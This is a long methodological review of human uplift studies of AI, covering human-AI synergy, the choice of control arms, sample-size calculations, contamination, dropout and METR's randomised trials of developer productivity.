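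Riedl and Weidmann also looked for synergy in the strict sense, where a pair does better than it would by always following whichever partner is more accurate on each question. On questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone, they estimate that pairs beat this baseline by a small margin of 4.6 percentage points.

They then applied a similar analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw a fixed AI recommendation with an explanation and could not ask questions. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. A conversation gives people more ways to discover an error than a single recommendation does, which may partly explain why the meta-analyses found such poor results for decision tasks. But the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of conversation.

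### Tasks chosen because models fail them

*CentaurEval*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses tasks designed so that people with AI should do better than either alone. Luo and colleagues compared four levels of human involvement. Their 45 participants each attempted four programming tasks, two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and two without, and had an hour for each. The researchers also ran five models with no person involved, then again with a researcher who fixed procedural failures but gave no advice.

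| Who did the work | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| Model, with procedural failures fixed | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| People with AI | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

The model figures are for Claude Sonnet 4, which did best of the five models when working alone. Fixing procedural failures raised its pass rate only slightly, so people must have contributed mostly in other ways, such as by working out what an unclear specification meant. The AI also contributed ideas, and 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it suggested.

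People passed 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with AI. Seven of those 11 extra passes could have been failures without making the AI look harmful, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, although the researchers' test makes it unlikely that there was no benefit. The gain was largest on hard tasks, where passes rose from 2 of 30 to 7 of 30.

Luo and colleagues built the tasks to require collaboration, so people with AI were almost certain to beat the models. It was less certain that AI would improve people's scores, because the tasks were screened for whether models failed, not for whether AI helped people. To find out how common such tasks are, researchers would have to sample tasks from real jobs before knowing which ones models can do, then measure how people alone, models alone and people with AI score on each.

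Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model. They tested the models available in July 2025, and newer ones may solve many of the same tasks alone. If so, the same 45 templates could yield negative synergy even with no change in the participants.

A trial at the consulting firm BCG selected longer tasks in the same way. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave each consultant two 90-minute data science problems that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Most of the consultants had no coding experience. One arm got ChatGPT (GPT-4) and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control arm got 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources.

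Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, by 49 percentage points on a coding task, 20 on a statistics task and 17 on a prediction task. As a group they fell short of professional data scientists who worked without AI, but those who already had some coding skill matched the professionals on coding and statistics. So a person and a model could sometimes do a task together that neither could do alone.

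The consultants who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage without it, doing no better than the control arm on later technical questions. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, and more inclined to overestimate it. Practice on two problems had apparently made them trust the model more without helping them judge when to trust it.

The researchers report 573 consultants in the trial, but 986 entered it and 487 submitted work. If having ChatGPT affected who finished, the people left in the two arms may not have been comparable, and the reported gains could be too high or too low.

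### Whether people only hold strong models back

All of these results involve models that newer ones have since overtaken. The strongest objection to including people is that as models improve, a human partner has less to add and just as many ways to interfere. Testing the model alone would then give a better upper bound on what anyone could achieve with it, and would be cheaper.

There is good evidence that when the AI is stronger than the person, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone. The effect for these cases was −0.54, one of the largest in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a clear example from medicine, a trial by Goh and colleagues in which fifty doctors worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have prompted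 it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why they failed to benefit. The biology trials with novices support the same conclusion.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain how this can happen even when the person knows something useful. Let v(A) be the value of the AI's information if someone used it perfectly, and v(A, H) the value of the AI's and the person's information together. Real people don't combine the two perfectly, and the resulting loss can be written as B. The person with AI then achieves v(A, H) − B, which is better than the AI alone only if:

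v(A, H) − v(A) > B

In Amin and colleagues' model, a person with AI does better than the AI alone when the person's extra knowledge improves the decision more than their mistakes in using the AI worsen it. One such mistake is counting the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor sees a worrying blood test, then hears from an AI that the patient is probably ill, and becomes doubly confident without realising that the AI based its answer on the same test. If AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the model predicts that the AI alone will eventually do better than the person and AI together.

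But the same mathematics shows that the model-alone score is a lower bound for an ideal user who can give the model the whole task. Extra information can't hurt someone who uses it perfectly, because they can always ignore it, so v(A, H) is never lower than v(A). Such a user could match the model's score by submitting its answer unchanged, and could beat it by correcting the answer wherever they know better. The model-alone score is an upper bound only for people who lose more by interfering than they add, which describes the average participant in many experiments but not necessarily the best one. The best participant is the relevant one for anyone worried about what a skilled and determined person could do with a model.

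How much a good user can add depends partly on whether the person and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, and the pair can only choose between their two answers. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 3% of the time, so a pair that always chose the right answer when either had it would be right 97% of the time. If the person is wrong every time the model is, the pair can't do better than the model's 90%. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove a more general limit of this kind for teams that combine finished answers using each partner's confidence. Their limit does not apply when a person and an AI talk and arrive at an answer that neither had at the start, which is how most work on a long task gets done.

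The objection is therefore strongest for short, self-contained decisions with a checkable answer, where the model is already better and has all the facts the person has. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches nearly the same conclusion from the earlier studies, but makes an exception for deliberately designed collaboration. A written medical case fits this description well, since it contains everything the doctor knows about the patient. With a real patient, the doctor can ask more questions and notice things that nobody typed in.

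Good design can reduce the loss even on written cases. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with traditional resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before the AI and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the joint scores. Working with the AI therefore closed much of the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but the clinicians still did not outperform it. This trial used a different system from Goh and colleagues' trial, so a better model may account for some of the improvement.

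On long tasks with scattered information, people working with AI often do better than an agent alone. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks that required finding and connecting the right files among thousands, including old versions and irrelevant material. The best agent met about 60% of the marking criteria, while people working with AI tools met 80.7%. Treating the agent's score as an upper bound would have underestimated what people with AI could do by about 20 percentage points. Newer agents may have closed some of that gap, but the same kind of error would occur wherever a model gets stuck on a step that a person finds easy.

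The model-alone score can be even less informative on open-ended research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got the same starting point as two human research teams, plus a computing budget but no scientific help. It did a lot of engineering and wrote two papers, but neither made substantive progress and experts rejected both. The agent's failure is not evidence about whether a scientist who supplied one good idea and took over the engineering might have got much further or wasted the week.

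A cautious evaluator who needs an upper bound should therefore test the model alone and with skilled, practised users, then take the higher score. That score is still only the best result observed so far. Asking a model to predict the assisted score is not yet a good substitute for testing users. *Kolab* (2026) collected over 115 hours of recordings of 50 professionals working with agents on long tasks, then tested whether leading models could forecast how the professionals would use the agents' contributions. The models overestimated the collaboration and struggled to tell good collaboration from bad.

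## Choosing comparison groups and keeping a long study valid

An uplift study is most useful when its result could change a decision. That decision determines who should take part, what the comparison group may use and how small a difference the study must be able to detect. For example, a developer might have promised extra safeguards if a new model makes novices much better at a dangerous task. Those novices can already search the web, so a comparison with people who have no computer would credit the model with help that a search engine already provides. If anyone can already download a similar model, even a comparison with web search would exaggerate the added danger from the new one.

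### What each comparison can show

Researchers can compare people who have the AI with several kinds of group, and each comparison answers a different question.

| People with the AI compared with | What the difference estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People with their usual tools but no AI | What the AI adds to current practice | What it adds for people who already use another AI |
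| People with internet search only | What the AI adds to public information | What it adds where older models are available |
| People with an older model | What the newer model adds | What AI adds in total |
| The model alone | Whether human participation raises or lowers the result | Whether the AI helps the person |
| Experts without the AI | Whether novices with AI reach a professional standard | How much of their performance comes from the AI |

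Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running human uplift studies. The practitioners described control arms ranging from basic web search to help from human experts. One pointed out that a control group always has some technology; programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had AI assistants.

An internet-only arm now takes some effort to create because search engines put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked those summaries and every chatbot they knew of. They let participants read online forums but not post questions, since answers from other people could have substituted for AI help. Comparison with such an arm gives a clean estimate of what AI adds to public information,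 but fewer people work without AI each year.

An older model is a better comparison when the decision is whether to release a newer one, but it can hide gains that build up over several releases. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 18% with last year's model and 20% with the new one. Uplift is 10 percentage points over the internet alone but only 2 over the older model. A developer could accurately report a 2-point gain at every release, and after five releases novices' success rate would have risen 10 points without any single comparison looking alarming. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping the same internet-only comparison every year guards against it.

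Researchers need a model-alone comparison to calculate synergy, but they can make one only for tasks that a model can attempt. In laboratory work, a chatbot can plan an experiment but can't physically carry it out, so researchers can test the model alone on only part of the task.

Experts' scores help show how much a result matters. An improvement from 10% to 20% brings novices close to experts who score 25%, but leaves them far behind experts who score 95%. But people aren't randomly assigned to be experts, so a difference between experts and novices may reflect motivation or years of practice as well as knowledge. The word "expert" also covers a wide range of people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to report experts' fields and qualifications and to disclose any differences between the tests given to people and to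 the model.

An expert comparison works best alongside an ordinary control arm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with both internet-only novices and experts. If novices with AI match the experts, the task may just have been easy, and researchers can detect this if the internet-only novices match the experts too.

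The two comparisons can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a frontier language model materially improved non-experts' plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Plans made with the model were sometimes rated equivalent to an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological plans. A developer that promised to act on expert-level output and one that promised to act on uplift could therefore have reached opposite decisions.

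The Amazon-led study by Gupta and colleagues also shows how closely a decision can determine a study's design. Safety frameworks usually refer to non-experts, so the team set a minimum and a maximum level of education. Biology participants, for instance, needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. The frameworks also refer to what a model adds, so the control group used a traditional search engine.

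The researchers then used three groups. One planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Comparing the first group with everyone who started without the model estimates how much the model helps people write a plan. Comparing the third group's two days is meant to estimate how much it helps them improve one. The second estimate is weaker because nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day's work. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the model's effect from the effect of the extra day.

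### How many people a long trial needs

A trial needs enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance. When the outcome is success or failure, the usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate expected in the control arm and p₂ is the rate expected with AI. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, which is the risk researchers accept of reporting an effect when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, where power is the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists.

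Suppose researchers want to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. The first term is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The square brackets contain 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and dividing by 0.10² gives 25. The trial therefore needs 7.85 × 25, or about 196 people per arm.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. This raises z₁ to 2.81 and the required sample to about 333 people per arm. With only 196 per arm, a team using the stricter threshold would miss a true doubling about half of the time. That risk may be acceptable when the claim is that a product makes people more productive, but a regulator worried about weapons could reasonably fear a missed effect more than a false alarm.

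Samples of this size are very expensive on long tasks. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours per person. At that length, two arms of 196 would take about 61,000 participant-hours, and two arms of 333 about 104,000. The trial had 153 participants and took a team of four more than a year. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million. At the same average cost per person, a trial with 392 people would cost almost $5 million. The real figure would probably be lower, since METR reports that most of the costs are fixed. METR also reports that good staff are harder to find than money.

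The formula gives a reliable sample size only if the guess about p₁ is accurate. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only about 6% of participants completed the main sequence of tasks. Detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% would take about 353 people per arm, far more than the roughly 76 they had. A larger pilot would have improved the guess, but a pilot of a task that lasts for weeks is itself a substantial study.

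Designing a trial around a specific decision can also reduce the number of people needed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused disease outbreak. If a government would change its policy only for an effect at least that large, its trial has to detect a rise in novices' success rate from 6% to 30%, which takes only about 36 people per arm by the same approximation. Such a trial would often miss a doubling, so a null result would not show that AI had no effect.

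By contrast, the developer in the earlier example would need about 6,000 people per arm to distinguish 18% from 20%. Direct trials between successive models are therefore impractical unless the newer model is much better or researchers have a more sensitive measure than success or failure.

All of these calculations assume that participants follow the rules. Contamination occurs when people assigned to work without AI use it anyway. If a fifth of the control arm does so and benefits as much as the AI arm, its success rate rises from 10% to 12%:

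0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

The true effect is still 10 points, but the trial shows 8. Putting 12% and 20% into the formula gives about 326 people per arm, two-thirds more than before. A common shortcut, dividing the original sample by 0.8², gives an increase of only roughly half because it ignores the greater variation in results at 12% than at 10%. With only 196 people per arm, the trial's power would fall from 80% to about 58%.

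### Rich description or statistical power

Some researchers think laboratory studies should stop pursuing these sample sizes. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a three-day pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab, half of them with ChatGPT. They concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies".

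The researchers argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a single test to be very informative. Regulators and designers need to know how AI changes people's behaviour, such as which mistakes people make at each stage and how they respond when the AI is wrong. The researchers also argue that neither group currently faces a yes-or-no decision that one answer could settle. They therefore treat direct observations as an outcome as important as the numerical results.

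While designing the study, the researchers watched an early version of the assistant tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A success rate would have shown only that some people got stuck. The observation suggested that stopping models from giving novices specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment could be a safeguard.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that the AI arm should have about as many people as the inverse of the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failure. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the study needs about 100 people so that it might detect a success that happens 1% of the time. They assume, with little argument, that these two probabilities are related. Even if they are, 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success, and a 95% chance would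 take about 300. One success in the AI arm also wouldn't show that the person needed the AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues for common standards, mainly because companies and governments already use these studies to make consequential decisions, and a small study can show a false effect or miss a real one. Variation between people is also one of the best reasons to randomise a large group, since chance then spreads the differences across both arms.

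Small trials that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect. With 20 people per arm and a true rise in success rate from 10% to 20%, the observed gain would have to be about 22 percentage points to pass the 0.05 threshold, more than double the true gain. With five people per arm, as at Los Alamos, no result could pass the 0.005 threshold, because a standard exact test would give a p-value of 0.008 even if everyone with AI succeeded and everyone without it failed.

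The trial-standards side has the better argument about decisions, because developers' safety frameworks contain thresholds, and a developer can't decide whether a model has crossed one from a description of how ten people used it. On designing safeguards, Romero-Severson and colleagues are more convincing. An engineer knowing only that uplift is 8 points can't tell which safeguard would reduce it.

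In practice the two sides want similar studies. The guidelines ask for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the main result, while Romero-Severson and colleagues would like a consortium to run one or more large experiments and use the findings to develop cheaper tests. Neither approach has much of a record. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines produces better studies, as the guidelines acknowledge.

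### Unequal and changing skill with AI

Long studies face problems that a one-hour experiment can mostly avoid, and the best available account of them comes from Paskov and colleagues' interviews. Of the 53 practitioners invited, 16 took part. They discussed 16 studies, three of which they don't expect to publish. Almost all the studies were randomised trials, and the median sample was 110 people. If a trial of that size had two equal arms and a 10% success rate in the control group, it could reliably detect an improvement only if the other group's rate reached about 31% or more. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, and most were in the United States. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how often.

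One common concern was participants' skill with AI. Random assignment should balance this skill across the arms, but in a small trial one arm may get more of the skilled users by luck. To avoid this, researchers can measure AI skill first, sort people into bands and randomise within each band. This takes little extra effort if they have a decent measure of skill. Finding out whether uplift differs between skilled and unskilled users means comparing two estimates of uplift, each based on half of the sample. Detecting a difference as large as the main effect therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the main effect itself, or almost 800 per arm in the earlier example.

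Training reduces the differences and gives everyone a reasonable chance of getting useful work out of the model. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course before assigning them to arms, so that the training couldn't explain a difference between the arms. A course of that length adds less than 3% to each person's hours in a 156-hour study. However, trained participants no longer resemble the untrained public, so a company that doesn't plan to train its staff would learn little from such a trial.

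Participants' skill with AI also changes during and after a study. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to show little uplift at first and perhaps much more after six months with the same tools. Another separated two questions that readers often confuse: how well people use AI now, and how well they will use a released model after several more years of practice. METR also warns that trials may underestimate real-world ability because many participants are slow to learn and because outsiders may later build better tools around a model. Researchers can address the second question directly by adding an arm of practised users, but they would have to find or train those users first. Reporting results by week is an easier but partial remedy, which shows whether the gap between the arms is still growing when the study ends.

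### Models that change during the study

An AI product may change during a study, unlike a drug in a clinical trial. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing far more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Changes to safety filters or connected tools, often made without notice, can have similar effects.

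If the AI model is updated during a study, the harm depends on who gets the update. If everyone in the AI arm gets it on the same day, the comparison between arms remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of model versions. If only some participants get it, people in the same arm are receiving different treatments. When a study enrols people over several months, later participants may also use a better model from their first day. Researchers can protect the comparison by randomising within each month's intake, so that the control arm also contains people who started at the same time.

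The simplest way to keep the model from changing during a study is to freeze its version. The developer must then keep that version running and tell researchers about any changes to the surrounding system. Researchers may also have to replace the ordinary app with a purpose-built one that has fewer features. The longer the study lasts, the more outdated the frozen model becomes compared with what other people are using.

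Hong and colleagues instead gave participants access to two major new models as they came out. The trial therefore tested access to the leading models of one summer, which is close to what an actual novice would have had. Its result can't be attributed to any one model, and participants had little time to learn to use the models added last.

Neither choice removes the delay between testing and publication. METR counted four new frontier models during the laboratory trial. It suggests running large trials about twice a year, with quick benchmark tests of each model in between. A trial could then check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. As METR acknowledges, this works only if a developer can still tighten safeguards after release. A developer can't do that once people have downloaded the model.

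### Contamination and spillovers

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that it is harder to keep people away from AI than from an experimental drug, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. Some software developers now decline to join studies that might require them to work without AI. At the 35% contamination rate in Shen and Tamkin's pilot, detecting the 10-point effect in the earlier example would take about 514 people per arm instead of 196.

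The most direct remedy is to restrict participants' devices. Hong and colleagues issued laptops and phones for use during sessions, blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, and banned homework. They also blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask friends for help. These measures suit a laboratory with fixed hours, but they would change the work being measured for professionals who need their own software, files and colleagues.

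A study's laptops cannot stop participants from using a chatbot in the evening, so some practitioners recommend ending with an amnesty survey, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. In the laboratory trial's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasional AI use. Surveys cost little, but some people will still lie or forget. A bonus for success makes participants work harder, as a real user might, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

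The safer main analysis, called an intention-to-treat analysis, keeps everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did. People who admitted breaking the study's rules may have been unusually keen or unusually stuck, so removing them from only one arm undoes some of the balance that randomisation created.

A second calculation can estimate the effect of using AI rather than the effect of being assigned to use it. In the earlier example, everyone in the AI arm and a fifth of the control arm used AI, so the arms differed by 80 percentage points in use and 8 in success. Dividing 8 by 0.8 recovers the true effect of 10 points. This works only if assignment affects success solely through AI use and researchers know how many people in each arm used it. The division increases the uncertainty in the same proportion, so it doesn't restore the lost statistical power.

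Spillover occurs when a participant benefits from somebody else's AI, which can happen even if that participant follows every rule. For example, a person in the AI arm might learn a useful trick and explain it over lunch to someone in the control arm. Classrooms, laboratories and workplaces all make spillover more likely, and a longer study gives participants more chances to talk.

Separate rooms and staggered schedules reduce contact between the arms, but they can also introduce a new difference. For example, an AI arm that always works in the morning might do better because people are less tired. Hong and colleagues avoided this by running morning and afternoon sessions, randomising within each, and keeping the two arms in separate spaces. They had to equip and supervise twice as many rooms.

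When colleagues must talk to each other, researchers can assign whole teams to work with or without AI. People in the same team tend to get similar results, so each additional member contributes less information. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between members' results. With teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 196 people per arm to about 372.

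### Expectations and dropout

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot. Those who have one may be more confident and persistent, while those who don't may feel disadvantaged and try less hard. The measured effect therefore includes the influence of people's beliefs about AI as well as the help it gives them. Whether that is a flaw depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. An employer wants to know what will happen when staff get the tool, including any effect of their enthusiasm, but someone comparing two models' abilities would want to exclude that effect.

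Participants will know whether they have the AI, but researchers can hide the assignments from the people who judge the work. In the laboratory trial, participants submitted samples under coded names, and two couriers who took no part in the scoring mixed the samples from different arms before assessment. This needs extra staff and careful record-keeping. Blind marking is harder for written work, because a marker may recognise a chatbot's style. Blinding the judges also doesn't remove the effect of participants' own expectations. A study that compares an older and a newer model can address this by putting both behind the same interface and not telling participants which one they have.

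Longer studies also give people more time to leave. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants quit or missed too many sessions. Dropout is most harmful when it depends on both the arm and how well people are doing. Suppose 196 people start in the control arm and 20 succeed, but 60 of those who were failing leave early because they have no AI to help them. If researchers count only the people who stayed, the control success rate becomes 15% instead of 10%, and a true 10-point effect shrinks to about 5 points.

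Hong and colleagues counted everyone who left as not having completed the tasks, and analyzed those who stayed separately. Counting leavers as failures keeps the original arms intact, but it also counts a capable person who left for a new job as a failure. If 16% of each arm leaves for unrelated reasons, completion rates in a trial designed around 10% and 20% will fall to about 8% and 17%, and the trial will need about 241 people per arm. Hourly pay and a bonus for finishing can reduce dropout, but they cost money and may keep people in the study who have stopped trying.

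### Participants and tasks that stand in for others

The people who matter most to a decision may be impossible to recruit. Misuse studies can't enrol terrorists, for example, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a persona with a life history and motives to make the exercise more realistic. A persona can make a volunteer plan from an attacker's point of view, but it can't give them an attacker's commitment. A volunteer may give up after an evening, while a few real attackers would continue for months, so an average across volunteers is weak evidence about those few.

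Cost creates a milder version of the same problem. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. A smaller sample of practising lawyers would have suited the question better but given a less precise answer. Companies could sometimes avoid this choice by releasing a product to different offices or regions in stages. If an incidental constraint such as server capacity decides the order, researchers can compare real users who have the tool with similar users who are still waiting. This saves most of the recruitment costs, but the company has to cooperate and not change the schedule.

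Tasks are also stand-ins, because a cyberattack or a biological project can take many routes and researchers have to restrict participants to one or a few to study anything. A null result on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. If a model helped with only one route in five and researchers chose one at random, they would miss the uplift 80% of the time. The interviewees suggested that organisations build a shared library of tasks, so that no one team has to pay to cover every route. The organisations would first have to agree on which tasks are representative and, in dangerous fields, on who may see them.

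Scoring each stage of a task gets more information from the same participants. Active Site's summary of the laboratory trial it led, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that success rates on single tasks and subtasks were closer to 50% than the 6% rate for the whole sequence, which made differences easier to detect. If AI raises success by two-fifths, the formula gives a sample of about 90 people per arm to detect a rise from 50% to 70%, but about 1,800 per arm to detect a rise from 6% to 8.4%.

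Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into stages that people can attempt even after failing the one before. Everyone then provides evidence about every stage, and researchers can see where the AI helped. But a person who receives correct materials for stage four hasn't shown that they could have reached it. The AI may also improve results on some stages without helping more people complete the whole procedure, if they still get stuck at a stage it can't help with.

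Measuring more scores also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test 20 unrelated subtasks at the 0.05 threshold and the AI has no effect on any of them, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. They can limit this problem by choosing the main outcome in advance and treating the other scores as tentative evidence. If the study is meant to inform a decision, the main outcome should usually be the result the decision depends on, even if a subtask would be easier to measure.

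## Studies of software developers and AI researchers

METR has spent almost two years trying to measure how much AI speeds up skilled technical work. In its first two experiments, METR randomly chose which of a developer's tasks allowed AI. By the second, many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR stopped trusting the result. In its latest experiment, everyone has AI, and METR randomly assigns which model each person gets.

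### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

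Randomising tasks meant that every developer worked both with and without AI, so a fast programmer lowered the average completion time in both conditions. If the researchers had given AI to eight developers and forbidden it to the other eight, one unusually quick person could have changed the result. If each developer's tasks are treated as a team, the sample-size correction for teams gives a rough estimate of the lost precision. With about 15 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, assigning AI by developer would have made the 246 tasks equivalent to only about 101 unrelated ones.

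The developers also settled their task lists before the coin flip, so each task was the same whether or not AI was allowed. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code or people may split their work into smaller pieces. The recorded time in this trial included any revisions that reviewers asked for, which matters because code can pass automatic tests and still be unacceptable. METR's *Notes* describe a later study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

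Becker and colleagues measured the change in time as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

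The measured result also depended on self-reports, since developers recorded their own hours for each task. But hours worked are easier to report than time saved. If a developer underestimates their hours by 10% both with and without AI, the ratio between the two stays the same. To estimate how much time AI had saved, developers had to imagine doing the same work without it, and nothing in the study could cancel out an error in that guess.

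Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the rest. Several of the likely causes were specific to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with high standards. The researchers warned against assuming that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would have the same effect. They also asked developers to split up any job that would take more than two hours, so the trial provides good evidence about short tasks within long projects in early 2025, but little evidence about giving a current agent a week of work.

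### How far a trial of 16 developers generalises

The interval from 2% to 39% leaves out a large source of uncertainty, because the effect of AI may differ between these projects and others. Working with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, a trial's result can be split into three parts:

observed effect = average effect across settings + difference due to this setting + chance error

Chance error here has a standard deviation of about 0.08, or roughly 8% in either direction. A single trial can't show how much the effect varies between settings, so one reanalysis estimated that variation from collections of randomised trials in medicine and economics, where the typical standard deviations were 0.22 and 0.31. On those figures, the choice of setting could matter three or four times as much as chance.

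The reanalysis estimated a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average across settings. Even under one of the narrower sets of assumptions, its 95% range for a repeat of the trial elsewhere ran from developers working 2.4 times as fast with AI to taking 2.8 times as long. These figures are rough, because medical treatments may be a poor guide to how much the effects of coding tools vary. Even so, another thousand tasks from the same 16 people would have reduced the chance error but not the uncertainty about everyone else.

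### When developers would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's effect. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. They supplied over 800 tasks, which the researchers again randomised individually.

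| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 estimates are consistent with AI making no difference. But chance alone would produce a change as large as the one from +19% to −18% only about 2% of the time, by a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. Better tools may not explain the whole change, because the ten developers who returned may have differed from the six who didn't. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called the data very weak evidence of how much more.

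More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, so the lower pay probably put some people off too. Those who refused were likely to be the ones who expected the most from AI, and METR has no measurements of their work.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

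An invented example shows how this biases the result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves a little time on six and a lot on the other four.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tasks | 60 | 54 | −10% |
| Four tasks well suited to AI | 40 | 16 | −60% |
| All ten | 100 | 70 | −30% |

If the developer submits all ten tasks, the trial will on average show a 30% saving. This falls to 10% if they hold back the four tasks that suit AI, and to 17% if they hold back three of those four. The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the submitted tasks. The error comes from the missing tasks, so recruiting more people who hold back tasks in the same way wouldn't help.

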